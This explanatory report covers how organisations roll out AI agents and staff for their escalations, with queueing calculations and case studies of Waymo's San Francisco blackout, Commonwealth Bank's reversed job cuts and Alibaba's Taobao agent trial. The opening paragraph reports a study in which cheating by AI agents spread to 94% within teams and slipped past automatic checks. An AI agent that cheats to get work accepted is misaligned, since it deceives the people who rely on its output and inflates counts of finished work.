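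The 94% shows that a rate measured on single agents can be badly wrong for a team of the same agents. It doesn't estimate how often agents cheat at work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task contained a fault that encouraged agents to break the rules.

It also shows why any count of finished work needs a careful definition of "accepted". If an automatic check fails to catch cheating, the number of accepted items rises as cheating spreads, and human attention per accepted item falls. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. Managers should also test agents in the same teams and with the same shared records they will have in actual use.

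## Rolling out AI agents in stages and staffing for their questions

An agent that works well for one team may fail when an organisation runs hundreds of copies, partly because the same few people have to answer every copy's questions. The organisation can limit this risk by expanding in stages, measuring finished work at each stage and simulating the next before it begins.

Suppose the housing association has tried its repairs agent on one estate and wants to extend it to twelve more. If each estate has its own tenants and staff, the association can run a stepped-wedge trial across them, drawing lots to decide when each estate starts. The manager compares finished repairs and human attention per accepted case.

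She can also run the agent silently on an estate before its start date, but this tests only the first step of each case. If the agent would have asked a tenant for a photograph, nobody learns what the tenant would have sent or what the agent would have done next. She has to learn the rest from the first live estates. A log of escalations, the cases and questions that agents pass to people, shows how often staff help. An observer who sits with those staff can time their answers, including the minutes spent looking up the case, and notice when many agents ask the same question, which better instructions might prevent.

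Faster service may attract more work. If the agent cuts staff time from 15 to 10 minutes per case, but tenants write 50% more often because answers arrive within seconds, staff work as many hours as before. Tenants may be reporting faults they used to put up with, or writing again because the first answer did not help. The manager should therefore count new faults and repeat messages per 100 tenants, on estates with and without the agent. This comparison works only if she randomises groups of tenants. If she randomised clerks instead, and any clerk could receive any tenant's message, the extra demand would reach both groups of clerks.

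### Updates, shared reviewers and redesigned work

Three features of agents make these trials harder to run than a trial of a model that flags X-rays.

Suppliers update agents often. Starting the agent on one estate a month would take a year, and the supplier would probably replace the model before the rollout finished. Starting it on three estates every three weeks would take less than four months, but would leave little time on the last estates to find errors that appear late. If the manager can't freeze the version, she should record the model, instructions, tools and permissions with every case. A new permission, such as booking visits without approval, can change the results as much as a new model.

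One team may also approve bookings for all the estates, in which case agents on six estates can fill its queue and delay repairs on the other six too. The trial would then show no harm, because repairs would be equally delayed in both groups. The manager can avoid this by giving the estates with agents their own reviewers, or by starting all the estates that share a queue on the same date.

The hardest problem is that good teams change how they work during a trial. The software team in Wang's example may respond to its growing review queue by sending routine changes to automated checks and keeping human review for difficult ones. Any gain then comes from the agents and the new routing together. People also stop seeing errors in the routine changes. Auditing the same random share of all cases throughout the trial, whichever route they took, would keep the error counts comparable.

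Redesign can also make old results misleading. In Wang's simulations, teams that kept all their past evidence almost always chose the better workflow while conditions were stable. When the ranking of the workflows reversed, the old evidence delayed the switch to the better one. A manager who has a year of results from last year's agent faces the same risk. She could give more weight to recent months, or keep a few estates on the older arrangement and check whether the difference still holds.

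### Ten staff for a thousand agents

Suppose an organisation runs 1,000 agents. Each one works for five hours on average, then asks a person a question and waits for the answer, which takes two minutes to give. That makes 200 questions an hour, or 400 minutes of work. Ten staff have 600 minutes an hour between them, so they are busy 67% of the time. Erlang's formula gives an average wait of about six seconds before someone starts on a question. In an ordinary week, the team would seem large enough.

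The formula assumes that questions arrive independently, but agents that run on the same model and depend on the same outside systems can all get stuck at once for the same reason. Suppose a supplier's website changes, and each working agent now asks a question every 30 minutes. The 1,000 agents would ask 2,000 questions an hour, while staff can answer 300.

The queue doesn't grow forever, because a stalled agent asks nothing more. It stops growing when the remaining agents ask exactly 300 questions an hour, which takes 150 agents. The other 850 are stalled, and each question waits nearly three hours. If S is the number of stalled agents, it changes at a rate of

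2 × (1,000 − S) − 300 agents per hour.

The number of stalled agents rises from almost none to about 240 after ten minutes, 540 after half an hour, 740 after an hour and 830 after two hours.

When the event ends, working agents go back to one question every five hours, and staff can start to clear the backlog. In normal conditions ten staff can support 1,500 agents, so they have room for 500 more than they have. The time to clear the backlog is

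5 hours × ln(1 + stalled agents / spare room) = 5 × ln(1 + 850 / 500) = 4.97 hours.

Dividing 850 questions by the spare capacity of 100 an hour overestimates the time needed to answer them, at 8.5 hours, because stalled agents ask no new questions.

Even a half-hour event would take more than three and a half hours to clear. Agents would lose about 1,280 hours of working time during a two-hour event and about 1,720 more afterwards, so a manager who measured only the event would miss more than half of the loss.

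The next table shows how changes in staffing and use affect a long event.

| Arrangement | Agents stalled | Time to clear afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ten staff, 1,000 agents | 850 | 5.0 hours |
| Twenty staff, until the queue is empty | 700 | 1.5 hours |
| Better instructions, so that agents ask every two hours during the event | 400 | 2.9 hours |
| Manager pauses 870 agents at once | Almost none | None |
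| Ten staff, 1,200 agents | 1,050 | 7.5 hours |

Doubling the staff barely helps during the event but greatly shortens the recovery. Keeping the backlog of questions from growing would take at least 67 people. Pausing 870 agents loses very little work, because 130 agents keep working instead of the 150 that would without the pause, and the paused ones can restart as soon as the event ends. The manager can also choose where the agents stop, which matters if an agent might otherwise leave a payment or a booking half finished.

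The last row shows the risk of expansion. With 1,200 agents, spare capacity falls from 500 agents to 300, so recovery takes 50% longer, even though ordinary questions still wait only about 25 seconds.

These results depend on agents stopping while they wait. Software agents can often start another case instead, which keeps them busy but lets the queue grow without limit. After a two-hour event, 3,400 questions would then be waiting, and at 100 an hour staff would need 34 hours to clear them. The calculation also assumes that questions flow smoothly and staff are always present. A discrete-event simulation can add shifts, breaks, questions of varying length and agents that block one another.

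### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first requests confirmation from a remote employee and waits for the reply.

Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. It also acknowledges that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and that the resulting delays added to congestion. The number of crossings measures individual outputs, so a car that waited 20 minutes for permission and then crossed safely would count as a success.

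The timeline below combines Waymo's (2026) account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the company's taxi service, with city records in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 | The first traffic lights fail |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation, where they have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
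| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level |
| 5:14 p.m. | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo car then blocks |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff first call Waymo's emergency hotline about that car |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Most reports came after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, probably because its cars were still in the streets and some had to cross dark traffic signals to reach a depot. In the staffing example, about 240 agents are stalled after ten minutes and about 710 after 55 minutes, which is roughly the time between the surge in requests and the suspension.

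#### How many cars stalled

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure counts stops, and some cars stopped more than once. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, which fits Waymo's statement that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

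Waymo points out that the 1,593 stops include some in ordinary traffic, so the count overstates the trouble at dark signals. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, objects that the count leaves out stops shorter than two minutes, which can also cause long tailbacks at a busy junction. Both objections are reasonable, and we can't tell from the count how much traffic the cars blocked.

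City records partly show the effect on others. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stalled Waymo car blocked a bus or tram, and one of these was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency says it can't separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, and it believes many incidents went unreported because its staff were too busy.

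#### The city's criticism and Waymo's response

The city's main complaint was that nobody at Waymo answered. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. One employee was on the line for 53 minutes. The remote assistants and the hotline staff do different jobs, but the same event overloaded both. There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers needed five calls and 38 minutes during another emergency and the mayor finally had to send a text message.

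Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, told a hearing in March 2026 that her colleagues had become "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles", according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. Waymo's representatives apologised for the poor communication. They said the company had not suspended service immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the power company's estimates of when the lights would return had been too optimistic.

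Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates that because some cars were blocking others, staff could have made the delays spiral by answering requests in the wrong order. Waymo has not confirmed this. The staffing example leaves out this effect, but a simulation of vehicles would need to include it.

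Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. In the staffing example, the alert allows an earlier pause, and marking the region lowers the question rate. The company also told the hearing that it had given hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

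The marking deals with only one cause. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo cars made the holiday traffic jams of July 2026 worse. On November 18, the company paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). These events show that many cars can still get into trouble at once for a new reason, though they do not show that remote staff were overloaded again.

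All of this is consistent with Waymo's good safety record. The company told the hearing that its cars in San Francisco had 88% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. A crash rate describes how well each car drives, but it doesn't measure how long an ambulance waits behind a stopped car.

#### What Waymo has not disclosed

At first Waymo withheld the number of stops as confidential, and Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes its refusal at a regulatory conference in January. Three weeks later it published the total. The taxi drivers' filing lists what was still missing:

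- the number of confirmation requests
- how long staff took to answer them
- how many cars stalled at intersections
- the average and longest stop

Without the first two, outsiders can't repeat the staffing calculation for Waymo. Waymo (2026) reports that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars, compared with one for every 100 agents in the example. But the ratio is hard to interpret without the number of questions per car. Waymo also declined to tell the hearing when it would have more capacity.

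Other companies are no more open. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven driverless-vehicle companies the office asked refused to disclose how often staff help their cars. Some of this information may be commercially sensitive, but a city planning for an earthquake needs to know how many cars might stop at once and how fast someone could move them.

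### Job cuts at Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank of Australia made the mistake of planning to cut staff before it knew how much work would remain. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. According to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*, the bank believed the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week.

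The Finance Sector Union gave a different account in *WIN*, writing that calls were rising, managers were offering overtime and team leaders had to answer phones. It took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank would not reveal its call volumes. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), citing the *Australian Financial Review*, adds that the bank conceded workloads had increased.

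The bank's figure would not have justified the cuts. If a call takes ten minutes and an employee spends 30 hours a week on calls, about 11 people can handle 2,000 calls in a week. The calls would occupy 45 people only if each took 40 minutes. The bank may have counted other savings, but it has not published the calculation.

Both sides could be right about the calls, because the bot may have handled 2,000 a week while other calls increased by more than that. The bank had about 2,400 contact-centre staff, so a 2% rise in the total workload would have required about as many extra people as the bank planned to cut. The bank could have separated the bot's effect from the rise in demand by introducing the bot to randomly chosen groups of customers at different times. Overtime and team leaders answering phones, two balancing measures a manager might track, were already signs of a shortage.

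### Alibaba's customer-service agent

The Chinese company Alibaba tested an agent before giving it to everyone, with better results. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised trial on its shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. For 17 days, 302 customer service workers supervised an agent that handled some standard requests and answered all other chats themselves. Another 345 workers handled every chat without the agent. The trial covered 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the agent started.

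Chats became about 3% (roughly 14 seconds) shorter overall. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within seven days did not change measurably, and neither did the average customer rating. The average rating combines two opposite effects. On the standard requests, which were about 6% of chats, ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. On the other chats, ratings rose by 0.09 points, and workers switched between chats less often. The agent seems to have left workers more attention for the customers it did not serve. Evaluating only the agent's own chats would not have shown this benefit.

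The agent completed 35% of its chats alone. The next table compares each group with similar chats that people handled from start to finish. Wang and colleagues read their logarithmic estimates directly as percentages, which is inaccurate for large changes, so the table converts them to actual percentage changes.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | 0.86 lower |
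| Software escalated a problem the agent could not solve | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower |
| Software escalated after the customer showed frustration | 9% | 50% longer | 0.93 lower |

In the last group, repeat contacts also rose by six percentage points. The researchers conclude that people should step in before a customer becomes frustrated. This is sensible, but the table is weaker evidence for it than the randomised comparison. Customers who show frustration would probably have given a person lower ratings too, and the researchers could not identify comparable customers in the group without the agent.

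The trial is also a limited guide to staffing. The platform sent workers chats in the same way throughout, so the trial did not measure whether waiting times fell or demand rose. Workers handled about three chats at once, so chat length does not measure staff time. Customers rated only 17% of chats. Repeat contacts about standard requests did increase significantly in a second analysis by hour instead of by day. Alibaba gave the agent to all workers the day after the trial ended, so there was no comparison group for measuring later effects.

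If Alibaba let the agent handle a larger share of chats, escalations would increase too. At the trial's rates, 1,000 chats would produce about 650 handovers to a person, including 86 with frustrated customers, so a staffing plan based on the 350 chats that needed no help would quickly fail.

### Rules to fix before each expansion

A manager who waits for trouble before deciding what counts as too much will be under pressure to keep going. She should write the limits down before adding agents, along with the version of the agent, the comparison group, the follow-up period and the conditions for going back, all of which Wang includes in the record of a proposed change. For the organisation with 1,000 agents, the operating rules might be these:

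| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Escalation rate | Alert the shift manager at 40 questions in five minutes, compared with about 17 normally |
| Queue age | Pause most agents when the oldest question has waited five minutes |
| Surge test | Before adding 200 agents, show that staff can recover from a one-hour event within two hours |
| Authority to halt | The shift manager can pause agents without asking anyone |
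| Stopping point | A paused agent finishes or cancels its current booking |
| Job cuts | None until finished work and demand have been steady for 90 days |

In the surge described above, the alert would go off after little more than a minute, because agents would ask about 33 questions a minute instead of three. The limit on queue age would take effect after about six minutes. By then about 150 agents would be stalled, and staff could answer all of them in half an hour if the other agents stayed paused. A limit on the average wait of answered questions would take effect later.

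The escalation rate also needs a lower limit. Agents may ask less because they have improved, or because an update has made them act without asking. Checking a random sample of cases where the agent asked nothing would show which is happening. Given the Alibaba results, the manager should also count escalations by cause, since a rise in frustrated customers needs a different response from a rise in technical questions.

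The surge test can start as a simulation with ten times the normal question rate. The arrangement with ten staff and 1,200 agents would fail the test in the table, since a one-hour event would stall about 900 agents and take nearly seven hours to clear. The organisation would have to arrange extra staff, reduce the number of questions or pause agents sooner. It should then hold a drill, with agents sending labelled practice questions at a quiet hour for staff to answer. The drill should include outsiders who may need help at the same time, because they can't get through on an emergency line that the surge has filled. SFMTA asks for similar exercises for driverless cars, both on paper and on the road, with requirements that grow with the size of the fleet.

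Someone outside the team that runs the agents should also be able to stop them, because the agents may delay other people. San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked him to take the cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A city can't rely on reaching an executive by phone. Rules that California adopted in April 2026 require companies to answer emergency services within 30 seconds and let local officials order driverless cars out of an area, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The DMV can also limit how many cars a company runs and where, how fast and in what weather they drive, CDLLife reports. It has since barred Waymo from freeways after incidents in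 construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

At the housing association, the electricians' supervisor could have this power, because she would be the first to notice if agents booked 40 urgent visits for a team that can make six a day.
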